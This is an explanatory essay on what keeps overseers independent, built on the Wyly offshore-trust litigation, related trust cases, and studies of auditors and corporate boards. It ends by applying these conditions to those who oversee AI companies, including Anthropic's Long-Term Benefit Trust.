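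The tax advantage depended on the trustees' independence. The Wylys maintained that they owed no tax on the trusts' investment gains because the gains did not belong to them. Over thirteen years the offshore entities used more than $600 million from untaxed share sales and other gains. Some of it went into Wyly businesses and funds, and some into property, art and jewellery for the family.

Three people served as protectors, never more than two at a time:

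- Michael French was the family's lawyer and a protector from 1992 until he broke with the family in December 2000. He also acquired stakes in a hedge fund and an insurance business connected with the Wylys.
- Sharyl Robertson ran the family office, which managed the Wylys' personal finances, and later became the hedge fund's chief financial officer. She was a protector from 1992 to 2004, though less active after 2000.
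- Michelle Boucher replaced French. She ran the Irish Trust Company in the Cayman Islands, which kept the trusts' records. Two of the Wyly trusts owned that company, so she could replace the trustees of the trusts that owned her employer.

Under the first trust agreements, the protectors could appoint and remove the trustee, inspect its records and advise it on any matter. Boucher once wrote that the ideal protector should know the Wylys' activities, be able to structure transactions, and be likely to stay involved with the family for a long time. This sounds more like a business manager than a guardian. The family sometimes considered setting up a protector company staffed by outside lawyers and trust experts, but never did. In 1999 Robertson told Boucher that lawyers had been advising her and French to step down in favour of people who were not US citizens. French stayed for more than a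 year after that, and Robertson for about five.

French and Robertson told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they did not decide for themselves what to tell the trustees. Sam or Charles Wyly, or someone acting for them, made a decision about a trust's assets, and a protector passed it on as a recommendation.

Occasionally someone forgot to phrase their wishes as recommendations. In November 2000 Boucher described a planned transaction to Sam's son Evan, who replied, "OK to proceed as described". Robertson warned Boucher that it was "critical from a U.S. tax standpoint" that the Wylys should not appear to control the trusts or the protectors. Evan agreed to be more careful and wrote that he was "just making recommendations". These emails are stronger evidence than a series of approvals, which might have come from honest agreement, because they show that the people involved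 were choosing their words with the tax authorities in mind.

### What the trustees agreed to

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the brothers in 2010 for hiding their control of the shares. Charles died the next year, and his estate took his place in the case. In May 2014 a jury found both brothers liable on nine claims, including securities fraud. Scheindlin (2014), in *SEC v. Samuel Wyly, et al*, then had to decide how much they should pay, which depended on whether the brothers had owed tax on the trusts' profits.

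She found that all the trustees' securities transactions came from Wyly recommendations and that the trustees had never turned one down. French and Robertson had told the Senate investigators much the same. They remembered trustees asking questions a few times, mainly about two Wyly ventures that kept losing money, but they didn't remember trustees refusing a recommendation.

The defence's innocent explanation for the trustees' behaviour was that most of the important trades were in companies the Wylys knew better than anyone, so a prudent trustee would listen to them. This reasonably explains why an Isle of Man firm might sell Michaels Stores shares when Sam Wyly suggested it, but not what happened with the Edinburgh Fund.

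On September 26, 1998, Boucher, who was not yet a protector, recommended that one of the trusts invest $10 million in this fund. Two days later she told the trustee that Sam Wyly's son-in-law ran it and that it had no prospectus or subscription documents. The trustee knew nothing else about the investment, but agreed to instruct its broker, Lehman Brothers. The next day Boucher asked how things were going, because the fund had already started trading and needed the money urgently. Scheindlin thought no independent trustee would reasonably have initiated such a transaction.

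The trustees also paid for the family's purchases. In April 1999 Robertson faxed Boucher invoices for $224,287 from an art dealer. She wrote that the protectors recommended that one trust "consider the purchase of collectibles and artwork", and asked for the money as soon as possible because the vendors needed immediate payment.

At least twice, the Wylys bypassed the trustees altogether. In October 2001 Keeley Hennington, then head of the family office, told Lehman Brothers to sell 100,000 Michaels Stores shares that belonged to one of the offshore companies. Charles Wyly had asked for the sale, and nobody contacted the trustees first. Hennington later apologised to Boucher, writing that she "did not know what problems it would cause". In June 2002 Sam Wyly told a broker to keep 100,000 Tyco shares that a trustee had ordered it to sell. The trustee had based its order on an earlier Wyly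 recommendation.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Wylys needed to punish anyone for disobedience. *In re Samuel E. Wyly, et al* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2015) mentions testimony that Sam had joked about firing the trustees if they acted independently.

The Wylys' trustees may have been fairly typical of their trade. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also interviewed Samuel Congdon, a Dallas promoter who had arranged offshore services for about 900 clients in six years. He could remember one time an offshore provider refused a client's instruction, when it would not swear to facts for a lawsuit. Promoters have a reason to choose obliging providers, so his experience is weak evidence about ordinary American banks. But it suggests that a settlor who wants a compliant trustee can find one quickly.

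### Why the trusts failed section 674(c)

The Wyly brothers created nearly all of their first group of trusts, the Bulldog Trusts, in 1992 for their wives, children and some charities. In the second group, the Bessie Trusts of 1994 and 1995, two foreign men appeared as settlors, each supposedly giving $25,000 per trust. One gave at most a dollar bill for each of his trusts and owed the rest, a debt that was immediately forgiven. The other put in $100, and his firm soon got work as a trustee for the Wylys. Scheindlin called these transactions shams and treated the Wylys as the real settlors.

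For the Bulldog Trusts, the Wylys relied on the exception for independent trustees, and the judge agreed that the trusts met most of its requirements. The trustees had the power to distribute income and principal, none of them was the settlor, and none was on the section 672(c) list. The trusts therefore satisfied the half rule, under which no more than half of the trustees may be subservient people from the list.

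The trusts failed because of another condition in section 674(c), which is that the trustees must be able to use their powers "without the approval or consent of any other person". The Wylys cited the 1976 *Goodwyn* decision and argued that the trust documents gave these powers to the trustees alone. Scheindlin disagreed, quoting the Supreme Court's remark that "tax law deals in economic realities, not legal abstractions". The Wylys could replace the trustees through loyal protectors. They expected the trustees to obey, and the trustees did, making no meaningful decisions except at the Wylys' request. Scheindlin concluded that the trustees were not exercising the powers alone.

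Her interpretation addresses a gap in the half rule, which counts only trustees. Robertson may well have been on the list as an employee of the Wylys, but the rule didn't count her because she was a protector. The Wylys could place their own people one level above the trustees and still pass the status test by using trustee firms that had no listed connection to them.

There is a serious objection to how Scheindlin closed the gap. Saying that a trustee needs someone's consent normally means that it cannot lawfully act without it, and the Isle of Man firms could have made payments without asking anyone. Congress also wrote a test of subservience into section 674(c) and applied it only to people on the list. If any trustee who does as the settlor wishes has failed to act alone, judges will be applying a similar test to everyone, including the friend or bank that Congress left out. Scheindlin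 would presumably answer that she required much more than subservience on a few occasions, but she did not explain in her opinion how much more.

Scheindlin might have been able to avoid the problem by relying on the Bulldog documents, which let the protectors add or substitute charities. The exception is unavailable if anyone can add beneficiaries, apart from children born or adopted later. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis had warned French in 1993 that a power to add charities probably made the Wylys taxable as owners. This would have been a narrower basis for the decision, since it depends on what the trust documents allowed and not on how the trustees behaved. Scheindlin also did not need to consider a separate rule for foreign trusts with American beneficiaries once she had decided against the Wylys under section 674.

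### What the Wylys had to pay

The SEC asked for about $619 million. Scheindlin ordered the Wylys to give up the income tax they had avoided, plus a quarter of their profits from selling unregistered Michaels Stores shares. She added interest but no further penalty, because she thought these sums would be enough to deter others. The final judgment followed in February 2015.

| | Sam Wyly | Charles Wyly's estate |
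|---|---|---|
| Income tax avoided | $111,988,623 | $58,896,282 |
| Share of profits on unregistered shares | $11,848,336 | $4,985,462 |
| Total before interest | $123,836,959 | $63,881,744 |
| Final judgment, with interest | $198,118,825 | $101,238,419 |

Sam Wyly and Charles's widow, Dee, filed for bankruptcy in October 2014, and the IRS then made its own claims. It asked the bankruptcy court to accept 64 of Scheindlin's findings and conclusions, including her conclusion that the Wylys were taxable as owners of the trusts. It relied on collateral estoppel, a doctrine that stops a party from relitigating an issue it has already lost.

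The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed in August 2015. It did not reconsider whether she had interpreted section 674(c) correctly, which was a question for the appeal court, and held that the answer was irrelevant to collateral estoppel. Two federal courts therefore treated the Wylys as owners of the trusts, but only the first considered whether the law required it.

After the court adopted the findings, the parties agreed that there had been large underpayments of income tax. The January 2016 trial covered issues such as fraud, gifts to the Wylys' children and penalties for missing tax forms. Houser found in *In re Wyly* that Sam had committed tax fraud, but excused Dee from the income tax underpayments as an innocent spouse. The court eventually allowed the IRS a claim of $1,107,672,719 against Sam's bankruptcy estate. The claim was much larger than the SEC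 judgment, partly because it included penalties.

### Can *Goodwyn* and *Wyly* both be right?

The 1973 decision can be reconciled with Scheindlin's because they concern different taxes. Quealy was interpreting the word "right" in the estate tax, while Scheindlin was interpreting an income tax condition that trustees must act without anyone's consent. That difference doesn't explain the 1976 decision, which was about section 674(c) itself and reached the opposite result from Scheindlin's, even though Goodwyn's trustees had been just as passive as the Wylys'.

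Fraud is a less satisfying way to distinguish the cases. The Wylys used false documents to disguise who had created some of the trusts, and misled investors about who controlled the shares. Goodwyn's accounts were a mess, but Quealy did not find that he had deceived anyone. A judge may be less willing to trust formal documents after seeing so many false ones. But Scheindlin's reasoning about the Bulldog Trusts would also apply to an honest settlor who told everyone that the trustees always did what he asked.

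The doctrine of economic substance looks more promising. Courts use it to disregard arrangements that change little apart from the tax bill. For a trust, they ask whether the settlor's relationship to the property really changed, whether the trustee was independent, whether anyone else gained an economic interest, and whether the settlor respected the restrictions in the trust document.

Goodwyn does badly on the first two questions. He does better on the question of whether others gained, because the trust documents barred the trustees from spending the money on him and the payments went to his relatives. The Wylys, by contrast, used the trusts to fund their own houses, art and businesses.

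On this view, *Goodwyn* protects a settlor who controls a trust for other people's benefit, but he loses that protection under *Wyly* if he also uses the trust for himself. The distinction is sensible, but section 674 doesn't make it, and can tax a settlor simply for having power over who else benefits. Warren Corning had to pay tax on his trust's income even though he could receive nothing from it. Scheindlin didn't limit her reasoning in *Wyly* to settlors who benefited personally either, so it probably conflicts with *Goodwyn*. Both decisions came from trial courts, and neither court has to follow the other.

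Akers reads *Wyly* more narrowly, as applying only to extreme facts. The trustees in that case followed every recommendation for more than ten years, and the family sometimes acted for the trusts without telling the trustees. If this reading is right, the mother can safely suggest payments as long as the bank decides for itself whether to make them. Akers also notes that the IRS had occasionally won similar arguments about offshore trusts before *Wyly*, as in *Weigl v. Commissioner* (1985), where the court treated a foreign trustee as trustee in name only.

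A broad reading that counted practical influence would worry many more families. Akers gives the example of a son who is trustee for his mother, an "overbearing mama" who makes all the family's decisions. Under that reading, the IRS might treat her as holding her son's powers and tax the trust in her estate. Advisers have not usually worried about this when choosing trustees.

He also points out that, oddly, Revenue Ruling 95-58 would have protected the Wylys from estate tax based on the threat of dismissal if they had kept the power to replace the trustees themselves, but only with independent successors. He is probably right about the threat, but the ruling covers only the power to replace a trustee. It would be little help to a settlor who phoned the trust's broker and gave the orders himself.

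Akers advises trustees to record their reasons for each decision, and suggests that "an occasional 'no'" may help to prove their independence. This is sound advice for an honest trustee, but a dishonest one could arrange to turn down a few requests that the settlor never cared about, much as Robertson corrected the wording of emails. A single refusal of something the settlor badly wanted would be stronger evidence of independence than many refusals of this kind.

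### Cases in the middle

A later dispute about Sam Wyly shows why Quealy worried about measuring compliance. In 2000 Wyly created the Wrangler Trust for his children, their descendants and his former wife, with two of his adult children as trustees. After his bankruptcy, the IRS argued that the trust was just another name for Wyly and that the IRS could therefore take the trust's property to pay his tax debt.

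Some of the evidence in *In re Samuel Evans Wyly* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2018) suggested that Wyly controlled the trust. He had apparently made it buy Norman Rockwell's painting *Rosie the Riveter* for nearly $5 million, and the trustees found out only afterwards. But when the painting sold for $12.5 million, the proceeds went into the trust's bank account. The trust also kept separate books and recorded its payments to Wyly as loans, and he or his staff would ask the trustees for approval when they wanted something.

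The court did not think it could decide the issue of control without a trial. Many of the fifteen factors it had to consider were little help, since any settlor of a family trust gives it property and is close to the beneficiaries. The IRS did win on part of the property with a different argument, that Wyly's transfer of a stake in a hedge fund firm to the trust was a fraudulent transfer under Texas law.

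The Senate investigators had proposed a way to avoid such inquiries for trusts in countries that the Treasury had designated as tax havens. The law would presume that an American who supplied or directed such a trust's assets controlled it. The settlor would then have to produce the evidence, which she is better placed to do than the IRS. The presumption would catch some settlors with independent trustees, and it would not cover trusts in the United States, such as one run by a compliant trust company in Dallas.

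### Levine's friend

The Tax Court again considered friendly fiduciaries in *Estate of Levine v. Commissioner* (2022). Marion Levine had made $6.5 million available to an insurance trust, which used it to buy policies on the lives of her daughter and son-in-law. She or her estate would get back at least that amount, but normally only after the couple had both died. When Levine died in 2009, the right to be repaid so far in the future was worth about $2.3 million. If the insurance trust had ended the arrangement early, she or her estate would have received the policies' cash value, about $6.2 million.

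Bob Larson, an old friend and business associate of Levine's who also helped manage her affairs, had the power to end the arrangement. He was the only member of the committee that directed the insurance trust's investments. The IRS argued that Levine and Larson could together have gained access to the money, and that the estate should pay tax on the larger figure.

Judge Holmes ruled for the estate. Larson owed a duty to the insurance trust's beneficiaries, who included Levine's grandchildren, and ending the arrangement early would have left their trust with nothing from the policies. Holmes would not presume that Larson's friendship with Levine would lead him to breach this duty. As in *Wall*, the court declined to treat a friendly relationship as a power, because the fiduciary owed a duty to other people.

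*Levine* doesn't directly contradict *Wyly*. Judge Holmes had no evidence that Larson had ever sacrificed the grandchildren's interests to please Levine, whereas Judge Scheindlin had evidence that trustees had done as the Wylys asked for more than a decade. A judge can presume that fiduciaries will do their duty and still accept proof that some of them did not. *Goodwyn* goes further than *Levine*, because Judge Quealy had such proof and held that it made no difference.

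*Levine* offers the mother some reassurance when she appoints a friend. But Larson's duty was clear, and breaching it would have cost the beneficiaries a great deal. When a trustee chooses between the daughter and the son, neither choice is obviously wrong. The trustee can favour the daughter because the mother wants it to, record a respectable reason, and be confident that nobody will prove a breach.

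### The settlor as his own protector

English courts can reach a result similar to *Wyly* without proof that a trustee was obedient. *Mezhprom v Pugachev* (2017) concerned Sergei Pugachev, a Russian banker whose bank had collapsed. He had put property worth about $95 million into five trusts governed by New Zealand law, and the bank and its liquidator wanted to use that property to recover what he owed them. Pugachev was one of the beneficiaries and also the protector, with power to veto payments and investments and to dismiss the trustees with or without cause.

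Mr Justice Birss considered these powers together and held that Pugachev could use them in his own interest, without regard to the other beneficiaries. Pugachev had therefore never really given the property away, and his creditors could reach it. Birss would also have found that the trusts were a sham.

The reasoning is closer to *Byrum* than to *Wyly*, because the court relied mainly on what the trust documents entitled Pugachev to do. In *Levine*, Larson's fiduciary duty stopped the court from attributing his power to Levine, but Pugachev was free of any duty and so could use his own powers selfishly. A settlor who wants the property to count as given away should be wary of a clause that lets a protector act without duties, especially if she is the protector.

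The mother is in a safer position than Pugachev because she can't receive anything from her trust. But his case is also a warning for her, because the next protector after him was his son Victor. Naming a successor in advance does little to protect the other beneficiaries if that person is likely to do what the settlor wants.

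## What keeps an overseer independent: evidence on appointment, tenure, pay and ties

Cases such as *Wyly* show that trustees can end up doing whatever a settlor asks, but not how often this happens or what would prevent it. Families tend to go to court only when a lot of money is at stake or something has gone badly wrong, and most trusts keep their records private. Researchers know more about other overseers, such as auditors and company directors, because there is far more data on them than on trustees. These overseers also often owe their positions to the people they check.

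### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly audits of heavily polluting factories by outside firms. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator, but the factory chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if the factory lost that control.

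The existing rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and a fresh certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

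The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new set of rules.

| | Ordinary audits (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
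| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the ordinary plants. This let the researchers compare auditors' figures with independent ones under both sets of rules.

Ordinary auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. Nearly three quarters of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. When the colleges remeasured, 59 percent of readings were over the limit. Across all the pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings. The new rules cut this to roughly 5 percent.

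Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. The improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, because the same firms reported more truthfully on plants that had no say in their appointment than on clients that had hired them.

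The plants also polluted less, though this result is less certain. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four researchers' own research network, reports a 28 percent fall. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group also affect the estimate, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

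The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where a plant was slightly over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

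The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Two comparisons give clues, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution jumped under the new rules at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants too when the colleges had recently rechecked one of their readings. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

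Gujarat's regulator adopted the main ideas. The regulator approved random assignment, predetermined fees and rechecks by academics in 2012 and put them in place in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors, so regulators can't pick favourites either. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. This arrangement rests on the plausible assumption that a client's money does little harm if the client can't vary the amount or switch auditors, but the experiment didn't test that.

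### What Gujarat suggests about trustees

The mother's power to replace her bank at will with another independent one is uncomfortably close to the arrangement that produced the false readings in Gujarat. The auditors there were certified outside firms, and many still wrote what their clients wanted. This evidence makes it more believable that the threat of replacement can influence a trust company, an idea Judge Nims dismissed as speculation in *Wall*. Such influence would still not be a legal right.

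But a trust company has more reason to resist than a Gujarat auditor did, because beneficiaries can sue it and it probably has a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in markets with a few large firms, though they doubt that it is enough. They cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

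Rechecking is harder to copy because a second laboratory can measure the same chimney, but no measurement can show whether the daughter should have received $200,000. An outside reviewer could still check parts of the bank's work, such as its fees, who first proposed each payment, and whether the bank had the relevant documents before it paid.

Random assignment would also have a drawback for a family, because a trustee needs time to get to know the children. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated audits, for a similar reason. The mother's trust document could name five acceptable trust companies, have the court draw one by lot for a ten-year term, and fix the fee in advance. But she could then no longer replace a slow or expensive trust company.

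Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors suggests that rotation does little by itself. An auditor has less to lose by reporting honestly in its final year with a client, but if clients choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work from other clients.

### Directors appointed after the chief executive

A company's board is supposed to supervise its chief executive, set their pay, and dismiss them if necessary. Shareholders elect the directors, but they nearly always approve the company's candidates, and chief executives influence who those candidates are. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. They measured the share of co-opted directors at about 1,500 large and medium-sized US companies between 1996 and 2010.

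On average, 69 percent of directors were independent in the usual sense, but 47 percent were co-opted. The longer a chief executive stayed in office, the larger the co-opted share became. The independent share did not reveal this change because new independent directors replaced old ones, keeping it about the same.

Boards are normally more likely to force out a chief executive when share returns are poor. Coles and colleagues measured the co-opted share of a board, meaning the directors who joined after the chief executive. When that share rose by one standard deviation, or about three seats on a board of ten, the link between poor returns and dismissal weakened by almost two thirds. Chief executive pay also rose by about 7 percent, or $345,000 a year. The proportion of independent directors explained little of either outcome. Supervision was weak where independent directors had joined after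 the chief executive and stronger where they had joined earlier.

These are correlations, and a good chief executive might stay long enough to see many directors appointed and also deserve higher pay. Coles and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing each company with itself over time and adjusting for the chief executive's years in office. Their measure of forced departures is also crude, because it counts anyone who left before the age of 60. It would include a 52-year-old who moved to a better job and omit a 61-year-old whom the board sacked.

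They also used a rule change to test for causation. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive took office, so the rule also increased co-option.

In this test, co-option was still clearly associated with higher pay. The effect on dismissals was statistically weaker, and the effect on investment was indistinguishable from zero. The method assumes that the other corporate reforms of 2002 affected both groups of companies equally, which is doubtful because the companies that had to change their boards may have been badly run in other ways. The test is fairly good evidence that co-option raises pay, and suggestive evidence that it affects dismissals.

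Later research partly supports these findings. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from its executives, especially if a co-opted director sits on the pay committee. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) links co-option to takeover defences, which also protect managers' jobs. It notes that the number of co-opted directors has risen since 2002.

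By contrast, *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds more innovation at companies with co-opted boards, and suggests that managers take more worthwhile risks when they worry less about being fired. The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* covers studies on both sides. Their findings don't necessarily conflict, since a board that is slow to dismiss anyone may keep a manager whose promising project failed as well as a bad manager.

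By this measure nearly every trustee is co-opted, because the settlor chooses the first one. A trust has no equivalent of the directors who predate the chief executive, unless a court or another outsider appoints the trustee. The board studies can't show how much worse a trustee would be if the settlor could also dismiss it.

These findings suggest that taking away the power to dismiss overseers is not enough to make them independent. A chief executive usually can't fire a director, though he may influence whether the company nominates that director again. If directors still supervise him less closely, it may be because they are grateful to him or because sympathetic people were chosen in the first place. Hilton Goodwyn also had no power to dismiss his trustees, yet they signed blank cheques for him.

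### Friends on the board

The usual definition of an independent director excludes people with financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive, but not the chief executive's friends. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied the boards of the 100 largest US companies between 1996 and 2005. They treated a shared university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry as signs of a social tie to the chief executive.

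Hwang and Kim found that 87 percent of the boards had an independent majority by the usual definition, but only 62 percent did when directors with social ties to the chief executive were also excluded. At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the thirteen directors were independent in the usual sense, but only five of them also lacked such ties. One of the other five came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university, and had given the chief executive's son a job.

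Boards where most directors met the usual definition of independence and also had no social ties to the chief executive paid that executive $3.3 million less a year, compared with average pay of $12.8 million. A majority that met only the usual definition made no significant difference to pay. Where directors had social ties to the chief executive, the executive's pay and chance of dismissal also depended less on the company's performance.

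Complicated companies may need both an expensive chief executive and directors who know the same business. Hwang and Kim reply that the extra pay was followed by worse results, which would be odd if it had bought better management. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the ties caused the extra pay. Their signs of friendship are also indirect, since two people from the same university may never have met and close friends may have nothing on the list in common.

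Ties among the overseers themselves may have the opposite effect. The University of South Carolina's *Board Social Capital and CEO Pay* summarises research in which chief executives' pay followed shareholders' returns more closely when independent directors had longer and stronger connections with each other. People who trust one another may find it easier to challenge a powerful chief executive together. A settlor who wants two co-trustees to resist her might therefore choose people who know each other well but hardly know her.

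If a rule blocks one kind of tie, people may rely on another. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to the other senior executives, partly through appointments. This didn't happen where the chief executive's social ties to independent directors had increased instead. The Wylys did something similar by using unconnected trustees and putting loyal protectors above them. But such ties aren't always harmful. Kim and Lu also found that companies outsiders had trouble understanding tended to perform better when their executives were more closely connected.

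For trusts, the studies of social ties mostly confirm the suspicion that section 672(c) leaves out people whose ties to the settlor could affect their independence. They don't provide a better list. For example, a ban on trustees from the settlor's university would exclude many strangers but still allow a best friend who studied elsewhere.

### Delaware's presumption of independence

Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, has given more weight to the stock exchanges' definition of independence. Senate Bill 21, which became law on March 25, 2025, rewrote the rules for deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, shareholders can't win damages or a court order over such a conflict if disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. For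 most deals with a controlling shareholder, approval by a committee of at least two disinterested directors is enough. A deal that takes the company private also needs the approval of disinterested shareholders, unless it is fair.

The amended Delaware law also makes it easier for a director to count as disinterested. If the board of a listed company decides that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, the courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. This presumption is "heightened", and only "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship can overcome it, according to the wording quoted in Duane Morris' *Court of Chancery Provides First Interpretation of DGCL Section 144(d)(2)*. Section 672(c), by contrast, presumes that the people it lists are not independent.

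Supporters of the bill wanted predictability. Companies had been considering leaving Delaware after several court decisions, and Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) says many saw the bill as an attempt to win them back. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) mentions the *Match Group* decision, which had exposed more deals with controlling shareholders to the courts' strictest review. The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks the new rules give companies "a clear roadmap".

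Opponents thought the bill contradicted established Delaware law and was unconstitutional, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* (Neff, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). Academics asked whether the legislature could limit the power of Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide what fairness requires. An investor in Clearway Energy took that objection to the state supreme court. The company's lawyers replied that the law set a framework for deciding claims for breach of duty and didn't abolish them, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026).

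On February 27, 2026, the justices unanimously upheld the new rules in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. They ruled on the legislature's power to make these rules and did not decide whether directors who pass the exchange's test are in fact independent.

The presumption first came up on June 15, 2026, in *Ayers v. Foley*, a case about an equity grant to the founder and chairman of Fidelity National Financial. A shareholder who wants to sue on a company's behalf must first ask the board to do so, or show that asking would be futile because most directors can't judge the matter independently. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer, 2026) explains that Vice Chancellor Lori Will also applied the presumption when deciding whether asking would be futile, which gives it a much wider reach.

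The shareholder pointed to directors who sat on other boards with the founder, shared investments with him and had other business ties. Will held that these facts weren't material enough, and that "a collection of trivial facts" would not add up to something material. Directors who decide their own pay get less protection. Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* notes that they still face a full review of whether the pay was fair.

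The argument for predictability is good, as it is for section 672(c). A company can't run a long trial about friendships before every deal, and the averages in the board studies can't prove that a particular director is loyal to a particular chairman. But if those studies are right, Delaware has based a strong presumption on a measure that is only weakly related to how well directors supervise.

Most of Cardinal Health's socially tied directors would probably still have been presumed independent, since a shared university is unlikely to count as a material relationship. Shareholders must also present their facts at the start of a lawsuit, before they can normally demand directors' emails like those that were among the best evidence in *Wyly*.

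The rules on dismissal add to the problem. Delaware lets holders of a majority of the shares dismiss directors without cause, with exceptions such as boards whose members serve staggered terms. A shareholder with 60 percent of the votes may therefore be able to dismiss the directors who have to approve his deal.

### Six conditions of independence

The evidence supports six conditions, some much more strongly than others. In a trust, the person being supervised is usually the settlor but can also be a beneficiary who wants money.

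1. **Someone else appoints the overseer.** Gujarat's random assignment and the studies of co-opted boards both support this. A settlor can't meet it for the first trustee unless she lets an outsider choose.
2. **The person under supervision can't dismiss the overseer, and anyone who can needs a good reason.** Gujarat's plants lost the power to change auditors, but three other things changed as well, so the separate effect is unknown. *Goodwyn* shows that this condition isn't sufficient.
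3. **The overseer's pay doesn't depend on giving the desired answer.** Auditors reported more truthfully when a central pool paid them a fixed fee, and apparently more so once accuracy earned a bonus. For discretionary payments from a trust, where accuracy has no clear meaning, a fixed fee is the safer choice.
4. **The overseer has its own sources of information.** The engineering colleges' measurements exposed the false readings in Gujarat. The trustee that put the Wylys' $10 million into the Edinburgh Fund had no such source.
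5. **The overseer has no close personal ties to the person under supervision.** Hwang and Kim's results support this, but they are correlations and rely on rough signs of friendship.
6. **Someone else chooses the successor.** Boards became more co-opted through ordinary replacement while the proportion of independent directors stayed the same. Whoever makes the choice must meet these conditions too.

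## Who can appoint and remove those who oversee AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have several kinds of existing or proposed overseers. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, a charity oversees OpenAI, outside evaluators review safety claims, and members of Congress have proposed a federal regulator. The six conditions of independence apply to all of these overseers, with the company and its executives taking the place of the settlor.

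### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep that balance. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the company says it intends the trust to be "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees".

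Anthropic's trust holds one special share, called Class T. The share earns nothing and carries no vote on general business, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts that majority at four of the seven, though one of those four seats needs a further approval. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders control that vote because a company they own together holds another special share that carries 50.1 percent of it.

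The trustees' main power is to choose the directors, who supervise the chief executive, co-founder Dario Amodei. The trustees can also advise, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to later notes on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Only one of them, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026, when one of the five seats was empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other three trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke,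 and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

The trustees now choose new trustees themselves, by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Before an appointment they must notify a committee of Anthropic's board, and Anthropic has said they choose "in consultation with" the company. Neither gives the company a veto. But if the trustees want to stay on good terms with the company, they may avoid a candidate its executives dislike, and nobody outside would know.

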